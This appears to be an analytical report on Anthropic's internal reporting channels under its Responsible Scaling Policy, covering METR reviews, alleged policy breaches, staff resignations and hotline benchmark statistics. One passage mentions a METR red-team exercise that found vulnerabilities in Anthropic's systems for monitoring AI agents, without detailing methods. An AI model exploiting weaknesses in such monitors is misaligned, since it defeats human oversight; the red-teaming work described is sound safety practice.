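When a company can veto a review that might embarrass it, readers see only what the company allows. This was less of a problem for the March and May reviews because Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was conducting them, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. The November terms are better still, since METR could also reveal whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

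#### What a procedural review could test

In these reviews, METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk. None of them is the roughly annual procedural compliance review under the RSP, which could check that the hotline works. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no procedural compliance review of Anthropic up to November 5, 2026, though Anthropic could have hired someone else to conduct one.

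Such a reviewer could learn a good deal without judging any technical question about AI. She could compare the hotline's log with the quarterly updates to the board. If the log showed 12 reports over a year and the updates included only nine, she would know that three had been left out. She could then check a few closed cases to see who investigated them, how long this took and whether anyone wrote down the findings.

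She could also file invented reports. One might allege that a document was late, and another might accuse the RSO, to see whether the accusation reached a director. The company would have to agree in advance and not warn the people who sort reports. Anthropic has accepted a similar, probably more expensive, test of its technical defences. According to METR's list, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

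#### Where Anthropic could publish figures

On its Transparency Hub, as updated on July 23, 2026, Anthropic describes three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel specifically for possible violations of the RSP. The entry includes no report counts for any of them.

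Because there are three channels, any future count of hotline reports could miss some breaches. Suppose an employee notices that a customer is using a model without its biological weapons filters. She would be right to raise an emergency alert, and colleagues might fix the problem within an hour. The weakened safeguard could still be a breach of the RSP, but the hotline's total would not include it. To make its figures useful, Anthropic would have to explain whether they include breaches that come to light through the other two channels.

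Clause 4(4) does not require Anthropic to publish the number of reports from staff. Risk Reports would be a natural place to publish it, since Anthropic already uses them to describe changes in oversight, as in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August.

### AIWI's transparency levels

AIWI separates publishing a policy from publishing evidence of how it works. A company reaches Level 1 by making its whistleblowing policy public. Level 2 requires it to report on use and outcomes, for which AIWI suggests these indicators:

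- the number of reports received;
- the share of reporters who stay anonymous, as a sign of how much they trust the company;
- the rate of retaliation;
- how satisfied reporters were with the process.

Anthropic met the standard for Level 1 when it published its policy in December 2025. OpenAI had published its own in October 2024. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had at that point published nothing or only fragments.

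AIWI gave Anthropic extra credit as the first of these companies to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But AIWI had been campaigning publicly for publication since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, and SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal process was about to take effect. The decision still counts in Anthropic's favour, because that law does not require it to publish its RSP reporting policy.

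Level 1 shows that a company has published its policy, not that the policy is good. AIWI explicitly excluded the policy's content, the strength of its protections, the company's culture and any past retaliation. A company could reach Level 1 with a published policy that sent every complaint to the person it accused, but not with an excellent system it kept secret. Publication lets others find such flaws. AIWI announced a separate assessment of the quality of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, based on a framework that the anti-corruption group Transparency International designed for internal whistleblowing systems.

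AIWI was hopeful about Level 2. Anthropic's December policy committed the company to checking compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", which AIWI described as the first public commitment of its kind from a leading AI company. AIWI did not know what the company would measure, or how, but thought Anthropic would become the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it published the results.

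The statement to METR addressed only the first of AIWI's four indicators, and only for one type of report on one occasion. Two months after AIWI's article, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped its promise to periodically publish information about internal reports. The company can therefore monitor the hotline closely without publishing anything it learns.

Even full Level 2 figures would need careful reading. If 18 of 20 reporters chose to stay anonymous, staff might have trusted the hotline, or they might have distrusted their managers. A company can also hardly measure retaliation against anonymous reporters unless they report it themselves. And if a quarter had only one report, publishing its subject and outcome might let colleagues work out who wrote it. Publishing annual totals would reduce that risk but delay the information.

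AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to show why the safety of internal channels matters. The whistleblower had first reported inside the company in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These percentages describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison, but if the groups were the same, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as everyone else. An employer can also more easily punish someone whose complaint it has received than someone who went quietly to a regulator. The figures are a good reason to want retaliation data from Anthropic, but they are not evidence that it retaliates.

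### How freely staff disagree

Press accounts from 2026 cover the company's culture more than its hotline. In November Nolan reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. She cited three former employees and two people familiar with the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

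Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but those who contact journalists may be unhappier than the colleagues who stayed. A company with a strained culture can still have a good hotline. The strain could even lead to more reports, if employees who no longer expect their managers to listen turn to the formal process.

Growth probably weakens the informal route that the employee described in 2024. A question on Slack works well when the person asking knows who will read it and how they are likely to react, but a recent hire in a company of more than 5,000 may know neither. Recent hires may need the hotline more than early employees would, and be less likely to have heard of it.

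In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi gives his impressions from conversations with people at Anthropic. He credits the company with considerable effort and finds more understanding and responsibility among its technical staff than at other AI companies. But he has also met people there who think Anthropic will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. Staff who think this way might not recognise a skipped procedure as something worth reporting. His impressions come from the people he happened to talk to, so they do not show how common either attitude is.

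More systematic evidence comes from a survey about AI capabilities rather than whistleblowing. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. The company relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the model could not automate AI research.

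Anthropic then contacted those five by direct message and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR said this was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 participants had all put the chance below 50% by the end.

The survey gives some reassurance about candour, because nearly a third of participants gave an answer that was inconvenient for the company, knowing it would feed into an important decision. But Anthropic knew who the participants were and followed up with them selectively. METR warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the messages.

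The company may have had good reason to follow up with the five, since it said that some of them had been thinking of an easier or different threshold. It could have guarded against bias by also questioning a few of the other 11, in case they had misunderstood in the opposite direction. An employee who reports a breach by email is in much the same position as the five when the company asks follow-up questions.

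## Alleged and admitted breaches, and how they came to light

Anthropic has admitted four departures from the RSP, all from the policy's first year, and outsiders have alleged several more. None of the public accounts mentions staff exposing any of these through the reporting channels, though they might be expected to include this if it had happened.

### The four shortfalls of 2024

Anthropic described four shortfalls in October 2024, when it replaced version 1.0 of the policy with version 2.0. It said it had found them by reviewing how well it had followed the old version. All four concerned evaluations, the tests that show how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

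| What version 1.0 called for | What happened | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| A round of evaluations every three months | One round finished three days late | Clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months |
| Particular placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy | Anthropic used other tasks without first amending the policy | Rewrote the provision, which it considered ambiguous |
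| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | Some tests omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
| Enough margin to give warning before a model grew dangerous, even with six times the scaling | The tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin | Relied on observation and rough predictions, and noted the problem in the new policy |

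Even the late round is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Anthropic called the old definition of the interval ambiguous. As part of its response to three of the four cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the policy. That is reasonable for rules that nobody had tried to follow before, but an employee who had reported one of these problems might have seen the company confirm her report and then relax the rule.

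Outsiders could hardly have found these problems, since they did not know when the tests finished or how staff ran them. Some employees did know, and at least one had already noted the missing techniques in an internal report on the model's capabilities, as part of the job. By then staff could also contact the RSO anonymously. Such a message may have prompted part of the review, but Anthropic does not mention one.

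### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented allegation since then concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* (2026) accuses the company of missing one deadline in section 3.1 of version 3.0, and possibly a second:

- When Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis.
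- When it determined that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had to publish the same kind of discussion within 30 days.

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. It published the discussion on April 7, along with the announcement, in which it said many of its launch partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". These partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

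#### The partners' early access

The RSP did not define public deployment. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment as the reason for its new risk discussion, even though the general public could not use the model. According to the post, Anthropic therefore appears to have counted access for selected organisations as public deployment. If so, the rule should have applied when the launch partners received the model, weeks before April 7.

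Anthropic might answer that the public deployment began only when it extended access to more than 40 further organisations. The author sees no principled reason to count those organisations but not the launch partners, whose software runs much of the internet. It is also unclear when the additional organisations received access. If they had it before April 7, the case for a breach is even stronger.

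One reader replied that a model is publicly deployed when a member of the public can use it. On that reading, this rule did not require a discussion from Anthropic even on April 7. The awkward paragraph in the system card could have come from an earlier card, or from a time when the company planned a general release. Other readers objected that the RSP would then not have covered a model used by outside companies but closed to the public. One of them was also tired of hearing that people had misunderstood Anthropic's commitments, and thought the company should stop making ambiguous ones.

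The allegation is plausible but unproven. It depends on an undefined term, and the best evidence for it is a single paragraph that Anthropic may have written carelessly.

#### The 30-day rule

The second allegation is weaker. Anthropic published the discussion 42 days after it began using Mythos internally, but the 30 days ran from the date it *determined* that the model could pose significant additional risks. If Anthropic made that determination after March 8, or never made it, it met the deadline. The policy did not require the company to make the determination before it began using a model.

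Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from a misaligned Mythos was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is unclear whether such an increase is "significant". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which produced a confident argument that Mythos fell under the rule. The author found that argument overstated and called the breach "iffy". The partners' access, the more serious of the two possible breaches, first came up in the same exchange, so Claude may have helped to find it.

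Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered either allegation. It had already reworded the 30-day rule in version 3.1, on April 2, so that the comparison was with models covered by an earlier Risk Report. In its public log, it explained two other clarifications in that version and otherwise mentioned only "smaller edits". In version 3.3, in May, it refined the rules for updates on individual models between Risk Reports. It did not connect either change to Mythos in the log.

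The author doubts that the details matter much for catastrophic risk, but worries that a company unable to follow its own checklist will also get harder decisions wrong. Outsiders learned of the possible breach from the announcement and the documents published with it, which included the missing discussion, so they could not have complained in time to get it published sooner. An employee who knew when the partners received access could have reported the problem in March, when a report could still have made that difference.

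### The security of model weights

Two other allegations concern the theft of a model's weights. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that models needing its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

Anthropic had weakened this standard on May 14, 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, in what it called a minor revision. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

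An outside researcher asked why Anthropic had needed the change so late, and suggested that its security might have met the new standard but not the old one, which could have put it in breach until the revision. The researcher had no direct evidence of this and also suggested innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

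The researcher also thought the change would affect reporting. A security-minded employee can test her company's defences by asking how easily she could steal the weights herself. But once the policy no longer promises to stop someone with her access, the answer does not tell her whether the company is in breach.

#### The cloud companies

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who had written about Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements the year before, accused the company of a continuing breach. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

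1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run copies of Claude in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights, and could give it almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with that access could extract them without much difficulty.
4. The RSP promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for those at cloud companies.

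Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether that meant a cloud company could not extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May revision dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said that the May revision put this threat outside the RSP, because he counts people at the cloud companies as "insiders". Habryka objected that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took the word to mean the company's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access.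 Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the *systems*, which a data centre executive could walk up to.

Habryka was about 75% confident that neutral readers would side with him, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. Karnofsky was still not convinced that his own reading was the unusual one, but he said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point.

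Habryka's reading of "insider" seems more natural, since Anthropic's list of attackers referred to "internal employees". But the dispute is about what the promise covered, and it is not evidence that anyone stole the weights or tried to.

Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before he published it, and another critic had raised the issue publicly before that. Under version 2.2, a message like his arguably obliged the company to investigate. The narrower clause 4(4) probably would not require an investigation, but an employee who received such a message today could ensure one by filing a report herself.

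### A promise from version 1.0

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of releasing a risky model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before it trained models at ASL-3. The definition was to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the policy had the thresholds but not the detailed tests.

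Anthropic pointed out that its current policy contained ASL-4 thresholds. A spokesperson also denied that the company could update the policy at any time, saying it had a defined process for doing so. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken even the original promise, since it had applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them.

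Version 1.0 stopped applying in October 2024. If Anthropic broke a promise here, the promise was no longer in its policy, and an employee who reported the breach in May 2025 would have had no current rule to cite.

### Changing a rule and breaking it

The same question arose on a larger scale in February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped what GovAI describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

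Many critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on the old commitments, and that abandoning them makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He credits the company with announcing the change before acting on it. In a second post with the same title, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good safety argument and can change the text again.

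Another critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. A third thought that most people had understood the policy to mean "we won't do this", when Anthropic meant "we won't do this unless we publicly change our minds first". In this critic's view, the company misled the public by not correcting that impression.

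Karnofsky, who had advocated the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were firmer.

In another discussion, an Anthropic employee argued that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". Asked what would count as a serious or wilful violation, the employee gave five examples:

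1. going ahead because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, without the approval of the board and the Trust;
2. breaking the commitments to pause and take safety measures when Anthropic is in the lead;
3. knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report;
4. redacting too much from the Risk Reports that external reviewers receive;
5. retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

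The employee accepted that a bad enough update could also destroy their trust in the company's leaders, but thought version 3.0 was a better response to the situation than version 2.2.

The employee's distinction has to be right for the reporting channel, because an investigator can check whether Anthropic obtained an approval that the policy requires but has no standard for judging whether the policy should have required it. The distinction does not answer the critics, who complain that the policy constrains Anthropic much less if the company can rewrite it whenever a rule becomes too burdensome.

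The distinction also makes timing matter. Suppose an employee learns on February 23, 2026 that her team is about to train a model without a safeguard that version 2.2 requires. She can report a breach if the team starts that afternoon, but if it waits until version 3.0 takes effect the next day, the same training run may comply, however dangerous it is. She could presumably still report a February 23 run in March, since it was a breach when it happened, but the RSP does not address reports about superseded versions. Even if Anthropic agreed that the run was a breach, it might see little to correct.

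She could also report a flaw in how the company changed the policy, for instance if the board had not approved the new text. If she only thinks the change is a mistake, she has to argue with her colleagues, comment on a draft Risk Report or speak publicly. The employee who gave the five examples offered to advocate internally for any concrete improvements that seemed right.

Most of the violations on the employee's list would be very hard to detect from outside. Someone reading a misleading Risk Report cannot compare it with the original test results, and the public does not see what external reviewers receive. Outsiders' allegations have concerned deadlines, definitions and changes of wording, which they can study in published documents. Anthropic therefore depends on staff reports most for the breaches that the employee considers most serious.

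### Two researchers who resigned

Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 attracted wide attention with their warnings. In the published accounts, neither alleged a breach of the RSP.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February and published a letter he had shared with colleagues. *Anthropic's AI safety head just resigned*, a short web article, quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wanted work closer to his values and sense of integrity. The quoted passages do not mention a rule, a decision about a model or an internal report, so an investigator could not have acted on them, though Sharma may have had particular events at Anthropic in mind.

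Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training models, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* published his posts in Croatian. He wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was trapped in a race, and that it believed nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to get there first. He wanted American AI companies to coordinate their pace, and thought that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

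Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower and reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He rejects the label. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he believes he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic is milder than his posts might suggest. He told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He worried that pressure to move quickly could make teams cut corners or skip steps in the oversight process. He also found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*,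 a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

A colleague who sees a team skip a step could report noncompliance, but a prediction that teams will skip steps is not such a report. Coxon told his interviewer that he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. The accounts do not mention him going to the RSO, the hotline or a director, and he probably had little to report under the policy, since he had not seen a breach.

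Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The company had also not issued a response when TNW published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hindustan Times later reported that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear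 of less responsible rivals. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

These people objected to where the company and its industry are heading, which the reporting policy does not cover. Their willingness to do so under their own names is a good sign for open debate at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence of whether a junior employee would feel safe accusing a manager of a specific breach.

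### The cases by route of discovery

The table leaves out the two resignations and the general dispute over version 3.0, because neither involves an alleged breach of a specific rule in force.

| Case | How it came to light | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Four shortfalls in evaluations, 2024 | Its own review | Admitted them and judged the risk minimal |
| Missing ASL-4 tests, 2025 (a promise from version 1.0) | A newsletter article | The current policy contained ASL-4 thresholds |
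| Possible breach before the security revision of May 2025 | An outside researcher questioned a published change | Called the revision minor |
| Espionage by cloud companies, 2025 | Outsiders compared the RSP with public information about data centres | The threat was outside the policy's scope |
| Late discussion of Mythos, 2026 | Outsiders, with help from Claude, compared dates and wording in published documents | No public reply found |

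The table cannot show whether the channels work, because it is made from public sources and could omit breaches that staff reported internally. Suppose Anthropic had ten breaches in a year. Staff reported eight through the hotline, the company fixed them, and outsiders noticed the other two. The channels would have caught 80% of the breaches, but the table would show only the two that outsiders noticed. It would look the same if nobody had noticed the other eight.

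Confidential reports that Anthropic resolves internally stay private unless the company discloses them, and it has said only that it may do so in serious, proven cases. Staff may even have reported some of the cases in the table. An employee could have told the RSO about the late evaluations before the 2024 review, or reported the partners' access to Mythos before outsiders knew of it. To find out, someone would have to compare the hotline's records with a list of every breach Anthropic knows about, however it learned of them, and even that comparison would miss breaches that nobody had noticed.

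## What studies of company hotlines suggest about this one

Anthropic's hotline records are private, so the best available comparison is with other companies, whose hotlines receive millions of reports a year. Those reports are a fair guide to how people behave when they can report a problem anonymously. But most of them concern matters such as bullying, theft or safety at work, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often anyone would report a breach of the RSP.

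### More reports, fewer lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock markets. It examined how much information the reports contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed them, and the length and outcome of those reviews. It also examined which companies had the most active systems.

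Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less in them, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In a 2018 post about the study, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, they concluded that a high count reflects an effort by managers to deal with problems early. For example, a company that hears about a harassing supervisor soon enough can act before his victim hires a lawyer.

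The study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage its staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better managers. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* adds that the companies that used their hotlines more were typically older and more profitable.

The data also came from an interested party. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* identifies the provider as NAVEX, which sells hotlines and benefits if companies believe more reports are a good sign. NAVEX was also Anthropic's supplier in December 2025, according to AIWI. NAVEX's interest is a reason for some caution, although the professors published their work in a peer-reviewed accounting journal.

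These studies suggest that a low number of reports at Anthropic should not by itself reassure anyone. The link between reports and lawsuits is less relevant here, because a breach of a voluntary policy will often lead to no fine or lawsuit.

### The latest benchmark

NAVEX also publishes yearly averages that companies can compare with their own figures. The latest are in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total.

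| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Reports from anonymous reporters | 54% | 55% |
| Anonymous reporters who logged in again after reporting | 26% | 31% |
| Reports substantiated, at least in part | 46% | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 21 | 28 |
| Retaliation complaints, as a share of all reports | 1.13% | 1.20% |
| Retaliation complaints substantiated | 18% | 16% |

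The two rows on retaliation are calculated from all the reports pooled together, while the other figures are medians across organisations. In 2025 the middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, so a company could get half the median number without being unusual.

NAVEX leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year. This makes its percentages more stable, but it also removes the companies whose staff hardly use the hotline, which are the most similar to a company that gets suspiciously few reports. The true median for all companies with hotlines is probably lower than 1.65.

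The anonymous share seems fairly reliable, since Safecall (2026), a competing supplier, reports 56% for its own cases.

### How many reports Anthropic might expect

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's registration statement. At the benchmark rate, they would file about 87 reports a year:

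5,300 × 1.65 ÷ 100 ≈ 87

This total covers every subject, including harassment and expenses. NAVEX has no category for breaches of a voluntary safety policy, so any estimate of the RSP's share needs an assumption. Two of NAVEX's existing categories give a plausible range:

- **Low assumption:** staff report RSP breaches as often as employees elsewhere report problems with product quality and safety, which make up 0.69% of all reports. That gives 0.6 reports a year, or about three every five years.
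- **High assumption:** they report RSP breaches as often as employees elsewhere report workplace health and safety problems, which make up 6.6%. That gives 5.8 reports a year.

The low figure may be more accurate, because few employees work directly with the RSP's rules. But Anthropic attracts people who care about AI safety and gives them a dedicated channel, which could raise the number.

These averages can also be used to estimate the chance that a year passes without any RSP report. If reports arrive independently at an average of λ a year, that chance is e<sup>−λ</sup>. The table shows it for Anthropic's present size and for its size a year earlier, which was about 1,960 employees if IBTimes UK's figure of about 170% growth is right.

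| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 1,960 | 5,300 |
| Expected reports of all kinds in a year | 32 | 87 |
| RSP reports, low assumption | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no RSP report in a year | 80% | 55% |
| RSP reports, high assumption | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Chance of no RSP report in a year | 12% | 0.3% |

On the low assumption, a year without an RSP report is more likely than not, even if every employee knows about the hotline and trusts it. On the high assumption, such a year would now be a strong sign that something was wrong. Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports about sabotage. Given the figures in the 2025 column, and because sabotage is only one part of the RSP, that was unsurprising whether or not the channel worked.

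These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and listed companies have the lowest median number of reports per 100 employees of any ownership type. Organisations that count only web and telephone reports have a median of 1.06, and using that figure would cut every estimate by about a third. New employees may also report less, and Anthropic has many of them.

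### What zero reports could mean

A year without reports could mean that Anthropic kept to the RSP, that staff did not know how to report a breach, or that they knew but were afraid to or thought it pointless. Staff might also have settled every problem on Slack.

Many leadership teams aimed for zero reports, according to the NAVEX article on the study. The article points out that a company can easily reach zero by not telling employees about the reporting system or not making them comfortable using it. It also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers reported that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

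People who use a hotline often feel pressure not to. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people, from board members to junior staff, in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024. Of those who had used a hotline, 54% said they had faced pressure not to report, according to Insurance Journal (2024). EY did not explain who applied the pressure or how.

Anthropic could separate the explanations by gathering evidence that does not depend on anyone filing a report:

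| Evidence | If staff have nothing to report | If they do not know the channel | If they do not trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of staff tries to find the reporting form | Most succeed | Many fail | Most succeed |
| An outside body asks staff anonymously whether they would report a breach | Most would | Many ask how | Many would not |
| The company explains the channel to everyone | Reports stay near zero | Reports rise | Reports stay near zero |
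| An audit looks for breaches that staff already knew about | It finds few or none | It finds some that staff raised elsewhere or did not know how to report | It finds some that staff deliberately kept to themselves |

The audit is the most informative test, because it starts from breaches. If an auditor found four missed deadlines and learned that a dozen employees had noticed them, Anthropic could ask those employees why none had filed a report. The first three tests are much cheaper, though, and the company could run them every year.

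The subjects of reports can also indicate whether staff understand what a hotline is for. NAVEX found that organisations with the fewest reports receive an unusually large share about accounting and a small share about conduct at work. It suspects that these organisations have not explained their reporting systems well. If Anthropic's hotline received complaints about late Risk Reports but never about pressure on evaluators, staff might similarly think it is only for problems with paperwork.

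### Anonymous reports and the people who investigate them

In the median organisation, investigators substantiate 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may have weaker evidence or leave out details that would identify them, or investigators may take them less seriously, so the gap doesn't mean that they are less honest.

Another likely reason is that investigators cannot get answers to their questions. At the median organisation, 69% of anonymous reporters never log in again after filing. Unanswered questions probably matter more in reports about the RSP than in reports of theft or bullying, because whether there was a breach can depend on a single date that the report left out. An employee who uses Anthropic's hotline can improve her chances a good deal by checking for messages.

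The median organisation substantiates 60% of the reports that arrive outside its hotline and website, generally in person, compared with 39% of web reports and 33% of hotline calls. This supports Anthropic's decision to encourage conversations with senior leaders. But the 60% figure may be inflated, because a manager who hears a complaint in person might record it only if he already believes it.

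The NAVEX benchmark can't help assess the most serious objection to Anthropic's system, which is that the RSO may investigate decisions he approved. None of the benchmark's twelve data categories covers who received or investigated a report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised a similar concern about OpenAI, where reports go through the legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf.

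Anthropic could compare how often the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and other investigators uphold reports, but it would have too few cases to learn much. Even on the high assumption, it would receive about 29 RSP reports in five years. If the RSO upheld six of 20 reports and others upheld four of the remaining nine, the difference could easily be due to chance, so an outside reviewer would learn more by reading the case files.

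### The risk of retaliation

AIWI cites two SEC figures, 75% of successful cases and 95% of documented retaliation cases, which seem to show that reporting inside a company first is dangerous. It does not date the second figure or give the number of cases behind either. It adds that the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by a lawyer who works on SEC cases, has therefore urged insiders to be very cautious about internal channels.

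Suppose both percentages described the same 1,000 whistleblowers, and employers retaliated against 100 of them.

| | Reported internally first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 750 | 250 |
| Suffered retaliation | 95 | 5 |
| Risk | 12.7% | 2.0% |

The internal reporters would face 6.3 times the risk. This ratio stays the same whatever total number of retaliation cases one assumes.

However, many people who suffer retaliation never win a case, so the two percentages probably describe different people. The ratio also depends heavily on the first percentage. Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012) describes a survey by the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, in which 84% of those who had reported misconduct outside their company had tried its own procedures first. Using 84% instead of 75% lowers the ratio to 3.6. If the true share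 were 95%, internal reporters would face the same risk as everyone else.

The cases that reach the SEC are also skewed toward internal reports that went badly. An employee whose company fixes the problem she reported usually has no reason to contact a regulator, while one whose company fires her has a strong reason. Neither percentage measures the chance that an ordinary internal report will lead to retaliation.

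Reporting anonymously is still probably less risky than reporting by name, because an employer can retaliate only against someone it knows or suspects has reported. AIWI's figures do not separate anonymous internal reports from named ones, so they cannot show how much protection the hotline adds.

The NAVEX data cover about 28,000 complaints of retaliation that people made through their own company's system in 2025. Investigators substantiated only 16% of those they could decide. Many complaints may have been mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove. Managers rarely write down that they moved someone to a duller project because she reported them, and an investigator may be reluctant to accuse a colleague without clear proof. People who have suffered retaliation may also avoid the system that exposed them, and NAVEX warns that few complaints of retaliation do not necessarily mean the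 risk is low.

At the benchmark rate, Anthropic would receive about one retaliation complaint a year across all subjects. The board would therefore learn almost nothing from a year without one about whether the company protects people who report RSP breaches.

### What staff at AI companies say

The evidence from AI companies themselves is thinner. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post for AIWI's campaign, draws on interviews with current and former employees of leading developers, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal.

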